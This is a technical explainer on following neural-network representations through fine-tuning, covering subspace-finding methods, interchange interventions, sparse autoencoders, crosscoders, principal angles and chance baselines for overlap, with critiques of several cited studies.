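# Tracking representations across fine-tuning: subspace alignment, held-out matching and tests of causal survival

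## What it means to follow a representation through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network. Developers take a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text in general, and train it on a narrower body of text, such as conversations or arithmetic problems, to produce a fine-tuned model. The two models have the same architecture but different weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each saved state of the weights is a checkpoint.

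Interpretability researchers study what neural networks compute internally. They often find that a model represents some property, such as the sentiment of a film review, along a particular direction in its internal state. Such a finding usually concerns one checkpoint, and it may not hold after the model is fine-tuned. Following a representation through fine-tuning means finding out whether its direction stayed the same, rotated, split into several, disappeared, or remained but is no longer used by the rest of the model.

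### Activations, directions and subspaces

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors, called activations, for each token at each layer. The activations that matter most below belong to the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs, which has one vector per token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a linear map called the readout turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 1,152 entries and passes through 26 layers.

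A direction is a vector u of length 1 in this space, and the dot product u·h measures how much of that direction is in an activation h. Some properties need more than one direction. A subspace is a set of directions, given by a matrix U with k orthonormal columns (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others). Its projector, P = UUᵀ, splits h into Ph, the part inside the subspace, and (I − P)h, the remainder.

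The columns of U form a basis for the subspace, and the choice of basis is arbitrary. In three dimensions, e1 and e2 span the plane of the first two axes, and so do (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2. Comparing these two bases column by column gives cosines of about 0.71 in absolute value, even though the plane is the same. The projector does not depend on the basis, because (UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ for any k-by-k orthogonal matrix R. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore use projectors, or quantities such as principal angles that depend only on the subspaces. Single neurons are a special case. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that changing one neuron changes a subspace that lies along a coordinate axis.

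### Changing an activation on purpose

A toy network shows how to test what a subspace does. Its activation vector h has three entries, with axes e1, e2 and e3. The base subspace, the one to follow, is the first axis, so U = e1 and P keeps the first entry and sets the other two to zero. The output is a linear readout, y = w·h, with w = e1. Two inputs with activations (1, 2, 0) and (5, 2, 0) differ by 4 along e1 and give outputs of 1 and 5.

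An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the receiving input, and replaces part of an internal state with its value from another, the source input. The run then continues as usual. For a subspace, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the new state as

h_r + UUᵀ(h_s − h_r),

where h_r and h_s are the activations on the receiving and the source input. In the toy network this turns (1, 2, 0) into (5, 2, 0), and the output moves by 4. Patching e2 instead moves it by nothing. The two inputs do not differ along e2, and the readout would ignore the difference if they did, because e2 lies in its null space, the set of changes that a linear map sends to zero.

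Whole-state patching replaces the entire vector. Because it involves no fitted directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as the reference for what the network itself produces at that place. Here it also moves the output by 4, so e1 accounts for the whole effect.

Ablation instead removes the subspace's content, either by setting it to zero, which leaves (I − P)h, or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. In the toy network, zeroing out e1 turns both activations into (0, 2, 0), which removes the difference of 4 between the outputs. In a real network, zeroing can produce vectors of a length that later layers don't normally receive, so averages are often safer.

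An interchange shows whether the content of a subspace is enough to move the output, while an ablation shows whether the output depends on that subspace. The results can differ if the network keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) both ablates and isolates one subspace, and compares the results with those for random subspaces. The random baseline matters because almost any disturbance changes the output a little.

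### Why the two checkpoints share coordinates

Comparing projectors assumes that the axes mean the same thing in both checkpoints. This isn't true of two models trained separately, because the basic architecture doesn't fix the axes of the residual stream. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. If a weight matrix W reads an activation, written as a row vector h, then rotating the activation to hQ and counter-rotating the matrix to QᵀW leaves the output unchanged, because (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation to preserve the computation of the whole network. One also has to fold the per-coordinate scaling of the normalisation steps into the neighbouring weights first. Every such rotation gives a network with different weights but identical behaviour, and the random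 initialisation largely determines which of these networks a training run ends up near.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in real models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update of each coordinate separately.

Separately trained models do not seem to represent information along the same directions, at least when they are small. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, trained from different random seeds. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An autoencoder fitted to one model reconstructed another model's later-layer activations worse than a constant guess would.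 After McCann applied a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. The rotation was about as far from no rotation as a random one would be.

Reconstruction is a lenient test, though. On McCann's smaller toy transformer, Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98%. A stricter test correlates each dictionary feature's activity in one Pythia model with its activity in the other, token by token, and the average correlation rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. So "the same model up to a rotation" is a rough description, and the evidence for it comes from one single-author preprint.

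A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, so before the first update all its activations are identical to the base model's. Later updates change the weights, but none of them draws new axes at random, and rotating the whole residual stream would not lower the loss because the output would stay the same.

The best evidence that the coordinates stay shared comes from copying activations from one model into another. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's open model Llama-7B on remembering which object is in which box. The base model got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. The researchers pasted the outputs of a group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from the fine-tuned models into the base model with no conversion. The base model's accuracy rose to that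 of the fine-tuned ones, whereas the pasted vectors would have been noise if the models had used unrelated axes.

Direct comparison of activations also shows that their largest components change little during fine-tuning, while smaller ones change considerably. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and found cosine similarities of at least 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning at all three layers measured. But a cosine over a whole vector mostly reflects its largest components. When Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder built for the original model, the similarity of the resulting features fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer.

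In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz decline to report cosines between a base model and its instruction-tuned version because, they argue, checkpoints have arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems. This is true of separately trained models, but given the pasting experiment, it seems too strong for a model and its fine-tuned version. Their caution is still reasonable after long or heavy fine-tuning, when the two may no longer share a coordinate system.

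### Three questions with separate answers

Whether a representation survives fine-tuning involves three questions: whether the subspace is in the same place, whether it carries the same information, and whether the model still uses it. Geometry answers only the first. For the second, one can fit a probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover the property from the activations, and score it on held-out inputs. The third requires an intervention. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which compares directions by cosine, acknowledges that a rotated representation can still implement the same algorithm and that a stable direction can be causally irrelevant. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for whole layers, where those that change most in fine-tuning are not the ones with the most components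 that matter for the task.

**A representation can change direction while keeping much of its information.** McCann also compared two checkpoints of a single Pythia training run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At a middle layer, a sparse autoencoder explained 91% of the variance at its own checkpoint but did worse than a constant guess at the other. Applying one rotation raised the latter figure to 73%. The test is as lenient as before, and the checkpoints span nearly all of pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about how far ordinary fine-tuning rotates representations. But it does show that drift within one run can make a direct comparison fail. In the toy network, we can show this exactly by rotating the activations and readout together by a quarter turn. The input change and the readout then both lie along e2, so the output still changes by 4, but patching e1 has no effect.

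**Fine-tuning can change how a model uses information while leaving the information in place.** Konrad and colleagues studied moral framing by writing 100 fictional dilemmas in several versions, including one sympathetic to the person who acted and one condemning them. They gave these to two checkpoints of Gemma-3-4B, one only pretrained and one also instruction-tuned (fine-tuned to follow requests). A probe distinguished the two framings with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the tuned one. Changing the framing from condemning to sympathetic moved the verdict, measured as the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", by 12.18 in the tuned model but by only 0.04 in the pretrained one, which is indistinguishable from zero.

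Ablation supports the claim that the tuned model uses the framing information. Removing a four-dimensional framing subspace at layer 25 shrank the shift by 99%, while removing any of 20 random subspaces of the same size shrank it by at most 5%. The claim about the pretrained model is less secure, because a model without instruction tuning may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, and framing would then have no verdict to influence.

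**A representation's direction can stay roughly the same through fine-tuning while the model's use of it changes.** In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops with a "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned for reasoning on the same texts, and in each model computed the direction in which activations shift shortly before a backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees. That is close for a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

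The researchers then added each vector to the activations while the models wrote, a technique called steering. Both vectors, including the one from the base model, made the fine-tuned model backtrack, but neither made the base model backtrack. In the toy network, this is what happens if the activations stay the same and the readout turns from e1 to e2. The input change is still 4 along e1, but patching it moves the output by 0. Steering is weaker evidence of use than an interchange because real inputs may never produce the added vector. Ward and colleagues also studied only one reasoning model. They found that it sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes didn't when it was present, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism.

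### Two kinds of training data

The phrase "training data" has two possible meanings here. The fine-tuning corpus is the text that changed the model's weights. The analysis training set is the collection of inputs on which a researcher fits subspaces, maps and matches after the weights have stopped changing. In a typical case, described by Grant and colleagues, the search for a subspace uses gradient descent, as fine-tuning does, but adjusts only the description of the subspace and keeps all model weights frozen.

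"Held-out" is ambiguous in the same way. Chopra fine-tuned on 2,000 examples for most tasks and measured activations on 100 others, which were held out from fine-tuning. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a direction on training pairs and measured its effect on test pairs, which were held out from the analysis. From here on, "held-out" always has the second meaning and refers to inputs used only for evaluation, not to fit anything.

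An analysis can split its inputs properly and still draw all of them from the fine-tuning corpus. If the fine-tuned model has memorised those inputs and the base model has not, a difference between the checkpoints could reflect that memorisation.

### The sequence of steps

The researcher splits one set of inputs into an analysis training set and a held-out set, and records both checkpoints' activations at the same layer and token. They then find subspaces in each checkpoint, measure their overlap and, if the coordinates have drifted, fit an alignment map that carries one checkpoint's activations into the other's coordinates. Using only the analysis training set, they pair each base subspace with one in the fine-tuned model, then check on the held-out set whether the pairing generalises. Next, they intervene in the fine-tuned model using three subspaces: the frozen base subspace (exactly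 as found in the base model), the mapped base subspace (the same one after the alignment map) and the matched subspace (learned anew in the fine-tuned model). Whole-state patching serves as the reference. If the frozen subspace has lost its effect, they test whether the effect rotated elsewhere, spread over several subspaces or disappeared. Each step has precedents in the literature, but no single study seems to have run all of them, so there is less evidence about how the steps behave together than about each one separately.

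## Finding subspaces in each checkpoint

The first step is to fit a subspace to the activations of a single checkpoint. Some methods need labels, some need pairs of inputs with a known counterfactual answer, and some need only activations. The choice of method affects every later step. For example, a researcher who finds the base model's subspace with a method that doesn't use the model's output must show that the subspace has a causal effect before testing whether that effect survives fine-tuning.

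### Methods that use labels

The simplest method is the difference of means, which compares two labelled groups of inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used it to find a refusal direction in chat models (models fine-tuned for conversation). They averaged the activations just before the model's reply, once over harmful instructions (μ) and once over harmless ones (ν), and took the difference r = μ − ν. Dividing r by its length gives a subspace matrix U with one column.

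Suppose we try this on the toy network with four inputs, whose activations are (1, 2, 0), (5, 2, 0), (1, 12, 0) and (5, 12, 0), and the label is "high" when the first entry is 5. The mean is (5, 7, 0) for the "high" group and (1, 7, 0) for the other. Their difference is (4, 0, 0), which lies along e1 as it should. The method works here because the groups are balanced in everything except the label. If the "high" inputs also averaged 2 more on the second entry, the difference would be (4, 2, 0), about 27 degrees away from e1.

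A linear probe fits a classifier to the same labelled activations. Logistic regression, for instance, fits a vector a and a constant c to minimise the cross-entropy between the label and σ(a·h + c), where h is the activation and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing a by its length gives the direction. With several classes, the weight vectors span a subspace.

The best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction along which the property changes the activation. Suppose the property changes only the first entry of h, but that entry also contains noise that appears in the second entry. A good classifier subtracts some of the second entry to cancel the noise, so its direction a points partly along −e2. Patching along a would then move the output less than patching along e1.

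### Principal components

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It centres the activations and finds the k orthonormal directions along which they vary most, by maximising the trace of UᵀΣU, where Σ is the covariance matrix. On the four toy inputs the variance is 4 along e1 and 25 along e2, so the first component is e2, which has no effect on the readout.

Chopra applied the method to the change between checkpoints, subtracting the base activation from the fine-tuned one at each token. In Gemma 3 1B, the change at layer 7 was close to one-dimensional, with a single direction holding 68 to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. At layer 22 the change was spread over more directions, and the largest one Chopra singled out held only 17 to 33%.

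### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace by its effect on the model's output. It needs pairs of receiving and source inputs, and the answer the model should give if one chosen property came from the source and everything else stayed the same. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how language models choose pronouns. In a typical pair, the receiving text introduces a technician as "they" and the source text uses "she" instead. If the model stores the pronoun with the occupation, replacing the activations in the right subspace with those from the source should make it continue the receiving text with "she".

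DAS trains an orthogonal matrix R. It rotates both activations, replaces k coordinates of the receiving activation with those of the source, and rotates back:

h_new = Rᵀ[M R h_s + (I − M) R h_r],

where M is a diagonal matrix with k ones and otherwise zeros. If the columns of U are the k chosen rows of R, this is the same as h_r + UUᵀ(h_s − h_r), the interchange intervention from before. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the counterfactual answer more probable. The output is U, along with its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions that produce the predicted answer.

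For the pair (1, 2, 0) and (5, 2, 0) in the toy network, patching a trial direction u at an angle θ from e1 changes the output by 4cos²θ. The correct counterfactual change is 4, so training turns u towards e1.

Standard DAS needs a value for k in advance. Trinley and colleagues used a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns it. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1,

σ((i − c₁)/β) · σ((c₂ − i)/β),

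which is near 1 between the boundaries c₁ and c₂ and near 0 outside them. Training moves the boundaries and gradually lowers β, so the weights end up as zeros and ones.

What a DAS subspace represents depends on how well the pairs separate competing explanations. In Gemma-2-9B, a subspace for the pronoun tied to the occupation scored 1.00 in a first search over layers but 0.52 on data built to isolate that mechanism. One likely reason is that other mechanisms, such as repeating the latest pronoun, often predict the same pronoun in the search data. Trinley and colleagues also chose each layer by its score on the evaluation set, which favours layers that scored well by chance.

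They then froze the trained rotations and applied them to datasets that isolate different mechanisms. The rotation for repeating the latest pronoun scored 0.99 on its own dataset in Gemma-2-9B and 0.12 and 0.00 on the others. In most models, though, the rotations for the occupation's stated pronoun and its stereotypical pronoun behaved so similarly that they appeared to be the same subspace. A trained rotation can also produce effects that the network doesn't normally have.

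### Neighbor distance minimization

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) divides the whole activation space into subspaces using only activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from the observation that many features exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". A network can give a group of mutually exclusive features overlapping directions in a few dimensions, because no two of them are active together. Features from different groups do occur together and would interfere if their directions overlapped, so training tends to put the groups at right angles to each other.

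If a subspace contains exactly one group, the activations projected into it lie on a few lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes groups, many more combinations are possible and the neighbours are further apart. NDM therefore rotates every activation, ĥ_n = R h_n, and cuts the result into S blocks of coordinates, ĥ_n^(1) to ĥ_n^(S). For each activation n and block s it finds the nearest neighbour among the other activations,

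n* = argmin over m ≠ n of dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_m^(s)),

and then adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_{n*}^(s)), subject to RᵀR = I.

The search finds pairs without using gradients. Each update of R then only brings the members of each pair closer together, and the search starts again.

The four toy inputs show why this favours the right axes. With one block for each of e1, e2 and e3, every value in a block occurs at least twice, so all nearest-neighbour distances are 0. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the first block contains 3, 7, 13 and 17, each divided by √2. Every point in the first and second blocks is then 2.83 from its nearest neighbour.

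Gradient descent can't set the block sizes, so NDM starts with many small blocks of equal size. At intervals, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and divides it by the pair's combined number of dimensions. It merges pairs for which this value exceeds a threshold, at most S/8 pairs at a time, and continues training until no pair exceeds the threshold. In the toy network, tilting the first block from e1 towards the unused axis e3 would leave all the distances at 0, but two blocks would then contain the first entry. Their mutual information would be high, so NDM would merge them into a plane containing both e1 and e3.

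Huang and Hahn also give a more general justification. The distance to the nearest neighbour is a rough measure of entropy, and a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged. Lowering the entropies of the blocks therefore lowers their total correlation, Σ_s H(ĥ^(s)) − H(ĥ), which measures how much the blocks depend on each other. The argument is heuristic because the standard entropy estimate uses logarithms of distances, while NDM uses the distances themselves.

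One test of NDM used a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. For each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature, chosen at random, and otherwise had none. After training, features from different groups were at right angles, and each group occupied five dimensions. NDM received only the 12-dimensional activations. It started with six blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six, each depending almost entirely on one group. Each block had one more dimension than its group occupied because the partition has to cover the whole space, including the two dimensions neither group used.

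The mutual-information step worked well in these tests. In a version with four groups, the pairs of blocks that belonged together scored 0.55 and 0.49, and all other pairs scored below 0.03. The rotation was less reliable. It sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block, and Huang and Hahn had to re-randomise the worst blocks to free it. This helped less with more features, and the runs with 160 and 400 features ended in imperfect partitions.

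In GPT-2 Small, NDM found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Patching effects were more concentrated in these subspaces than in those found by the baselines. But each subspace started with at least 32 dimensions, so a property that takes up only one or two, as sentiment may, would share its subspace with other information.

### Freezing the reader or refitting it

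With two checkpoints, a researcher can also choose between fitting a reader (a probe, rotation or dictionary) on the base model and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, or fitting a new reader on each checkpoint. A frozen reader keeps its labels, so researchers can compare the same feature across checkpoints on every input, but it may miss new directions or describe them badly. A refitted reader adapts to the fine-tuned model, but its subspaces come in no particular order and need to be matched to the base model's. A possible compromise is to fit a map between the checkpoints and use it to transfer the reader. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred sparse autoencoder weights this way between models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

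Most evidence on frozen readers comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE computes features z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) from an activation h and reconstructs the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the directions of any set of features span a subspace.

There are two common ways to measure a feature's drift with a frozen SAE. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the change in the feature's mean activation over a set of inputs, which shows whether training strengthened or weakened it. *From Weights to Features* (2026) averages the absolute change in activation on each input. If a feature's activation rises by 1 on half the inputs and falls by 1 on the rest, the first measure gives 0 and the second gives 1.

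Chopra's comparison of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning, in which SAE features changed but raw activations barely moved, used a frozen reader. The drift grew throughout training. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the cosine similarity of the features at layer 22 fell to 0.74 after 400 of the 2,000 training examples and to 0.56 by the end. At layer 7, it was still 0.87 at the end. Chopra's "base" model was already instruction-tuned, so these figures show the effect of additional fine-tuning, not of turning a pretrained model into a chat model.

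An example shows how the two similarities can differ so much. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (20, 1, 0) to (20, 0, 1). The cosine between them is 0.998, because the large first entry dominates. An SAE that subtracts a constant (20, 0, 0) and has features along e2 and e3 produces the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Chopra argues that any change in the output of a frozen SAE reflects a genuine shift in representation. The activations must have moved, but the size of the drift also depends on the SAE. Each feature switches off below a threshold, so a small movement near that threshold can turn the feature on or off. Randomly perturbing the activations by the same amount as fine-tuning moved them would show how much drift to expect from this thresholding alone.

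The drift may also be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applied one SAE to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematics and found a small subset of features accounted for most of the change.

A base-trained SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well even when different features are active. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, confirmed earlier findings of good reconstruction. Inserting a base-trained SAE into an instruction-tuned model raised its prediction loss only slightly more than inserting one trained on that model. The gap was larger in unexplained variance, a stricter measure. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found similar results for Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, except at the deepest layer.

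Galichin and colleagues extended this to six pairs of base and chat models and separated the effect of the weights from that of the text. When they gave the base models chat conversations instead of ordinary web text, unexplained variance rose by about 5%. Switching to the chat models on the same conversations added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the text, and changing the model and the text together would make it look like an effect of fine-tuning.

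Galichin and colleagues then compared which features were active in each model on the same tokens, using only the 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. The overlap, measured as shared active features divided by all features active in either model, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Yet the SAE's reconstruction error on the chat activations was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate, and call this feature drift. However, some loss of overlap was inevitable because they chose tokens on which the activations already differed.

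Their case study on refusal in Gemma-2-2B adds an intervention. They combined the 64 base-SAE features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the chat model. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses from 1.0 to about 0.1. When they chose the 64 features in the same way from the base model's activations, the share fell only to about 0.7. The two sets had five features in common. This is good evidence that a base dictionary contains directions that control refusal in the chat model. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates nothing new, because the best combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the actual refusal direction, which leaves 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained.

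Reconstruction also doesn't reliably show whether the features remain useful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found that reconstruction drifted strongly in Gemma's deeper layers, but results on tests of individual features did not decline as strongly or persistently.

### Joint dictionaries

A crosscoder avoids the choice between freezing and refitting by training one dictionary on both checkpoints. Each feature j has a single activation f_j(x), computed from both models' activations on the input x, but two directions, one for each model:

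h̃_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base, and h̃_chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat.

The two directions are already paired. If a feature's base direction has near-zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this inference often fails. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, f_j(x)(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖), summed over features. The penalty can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model represents the feature. It also penalizes one shared feature as much as two separate ones, so training may split a shared concept into two features. For example, if both directions have length 1, the penalty is 2f for a shared feature and f + f for a base-only copy plus a chat-only copy.

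To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model's reconstruction and in what the reconstruction had missed. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at the middle layer. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only failed the test. A different rule called BatchTopK largely fixed the problem, and most of the chat-only features it found passed. BatchTopK has no penalty on length and keeps only the n·k strongest activations in a batch of n inputs, so a concept split into two features takes up two of those activations instead of one.

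*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to argue that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses features that seem to exist only in the base model. An L1 penalty could create these base-only features by splitting shared concepts, so the suppression finding needs a check like Minder and colleagues'. A crosscoder also learns how to pair features across models during training, so its pairing needs testing on held-out data like any other match.

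### How much refitting changes on its own

If a researcher refits an SAE on each checkpoint, a quarter of the base features could lack a close counterpart in the fine-tuned model even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same activations in the same order, and varied only the random initialisation. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half the features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and about 10% in almost none. Training for longer reduced this last group only to about 8%.

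The researcher therefore needs to fit several readers for each checkpoint, using different seeds. The average disagreement between readers of the same checkpoint gives a noise floor, and only disagreement between checkpoints above that floor can count as evidence of fine-tuning. DAS and NDM need the same control because their training can end in different solutions. Difference of means and principal components have no random initialisation, but they depend on the choice of inputs, so the researcher can estimate their noise floor by refitting them on random resamples of the analysis training set.

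Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappeared were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that the main directions of one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 features in a plane inside a 32-dimensional space, along with 80 features in general position. SAEs recovered the 80 individually almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

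The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less clear-cut, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would already overlap by about 60%. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features nearly vanished, which is a stronger sign that these features reflect the model.

The noise floor also depends on the type of SAE. The figures above are for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active per token. SAEs with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active features had only 0.3% unstable features, but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. A floor measured with one kind of SAE therefore doesn't apply to another, and the seed runs have to use the same settings as the comparison between checkpoints.

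## Measuring overlap and putting two checkpoints in common coordinates

After fitting a subspace to each checkpoint, we measure how far apart the two subspaces are. Let U and V be matrices whose k orthonormal columns span the base and fine-tuned subspaces of a d-dimensional activation space. If the coordinates have drifted between checkpoints, the measured distance also depends on which alignment map we choose.

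### Principal angles and overlap

Two directions u and v have one angle between them, whose cosine is |u·v|. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. The smallest, θ₁, is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to those vectors, and so on. The singular values of the k-by-k matrix UᵀV give all of them at once:

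cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV).

Like projectors, these angles don't depend on the choice of bases. The normalised overlap summarises them in one number between 0 and 1,

‖UᵀV‖²_F / k = (1/k) Σᵢ cos²θᵢ,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The overlap is the average share of its squared length that a vector from one subspace keeps when we project it onto the other.

Suppose fine-tuning rotates the toy network's activations and readout by 30 degrees in the plane of e1 and e2. The base subspace is U = e1, and the same content now lies along V = (0.87, 0.5, 0). The cosine between U and V is 0.87, and the overlap is 0.75.

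For subspaces with more than one dimension, it's worth reporting the principal angles as well as the overlap, because different changes can produce the same overlap. Suppose a plane spanned by e1 and e2 becomes the plane spanned by e1 and e3. One direction is unchanged and the other is now orthogonal to the original plane, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap is 0.5. The overlap is also 0.5 for two planes in four dimensions when both angles are 45 degrees, but then every direction has moved 45 degrees away from the original plane.

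Some papers use the square root of this overlap. For example, *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines the similarity of two fine-tuning tasks as ‖UᵀV‖_F/√k, where U and V come from the weight updates each task produced. On this scale, the toy rotation scores 0.87 instead of 0.75.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

To interpret an overlap, we need to know what unrelated subspaces would give. Fix U and choose V uniformly at random. The average of the projector VVᵀ can't favour any direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Every VVᵀ has trace k, so that multiple is k/d. The expected overlap is therefore

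tr(UUᵀ · E[VVᵀ]) / k = (k/d) · tr(UUᵀ) / k = k/d.

For k = 10 and d = 4,096, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.0024, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.01 would be far above chance, although the subspaces would be almost perpendicular.

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, didn't compute this value for the principal angles, which affects how to interpret the results. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them, then subtracted the base activations from the fine-tuned ones and trained SAEs on the differences. The study compared the 256 main directions of each new dictionary with those of an SAE for the base model. The principal angles averaged 73.7 degrees over 24 combinations of layer and adapter rank, and none were below 20 degrees. Prasanth K concludes that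 the two subspaces are substantially separated.

Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space (k/d = 0.071) have principal angles that average about 77 degrees and are almost never below 59. The measured subspaces are slightly closer together than random ones.

The study's cosines have the same problem. For each direction in a new dictionary, Prasanth K found the most similar of the 16,384 directions in the base dictionary, and these best matches had an average cosine of 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.067. The paper gives the random expectation as roughly 0, which is correct only for a single pair. The two dictionaries look nearly unrelated, since a dictionary of untrained random directions would score about the same. The 74-degree angle also doesn't measure how far any base subspace rotated, because the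 study compared the base dictionary with the change in activations, not with the fine-tuned activations themselves.

The baseline k/d often underestimates chance overlap because activations don't fill the space evenly. If both subspaces come from data that mostly varies within m dimensions, the chance value is closer to k/m. With k = 10 and m = 200, that is 0.05, about twenty times the k/d value for d = 4,096. A better baseline draws random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

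The reference for the upper end of the scale is the overlap between two refits on the base model, which measures how much the subspace varies from refitting alone. If the two refits overlap by only 0.8, an overlap of 0.78 between the base and fine-tuned subspaces is little evidence that fine-tuning moved the subspace.

### Why similar weights don't imply similar activations

In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) report much higher overlaps, but between weights. They fine-tuned ViT-Large, an image model, on eight classification datasets and decomposed its attention layers' query, key and value matrices before and after fine-tuning. From each matrix they kept enough singular vectors to cover 95% of the total squared singular values. The original and fine-tuned subspaces overlapped by more than 99.5% on every dataset. Chance can't explain this, because such subspaces often take up 10 to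 50% of the dimensions, so random ones would overlap by only 10 to 50%.

High overlap between weight subspaces doesn't show that the activations barely moved, because two weight matrices can have identical subspaces and still map the same input to different outputs. Suppose a layer copies the first two entries of its input to its output, and fine-tuning makes it swap them. Both versions read from the plane of e1 and e2 and write to the same plane, so the overlap is 1, but a property that used to come out along e1 now comes out along e2. CERSA, the fine-tuning method that Ge and colleagues propose, relies on being able to change a layer's outputs within fixed subspaces. It keeps the main singular vectors of the original weights fixed and trains only the smaller matrix between them, and its average scores are slightly better than those of full fine-tuning.

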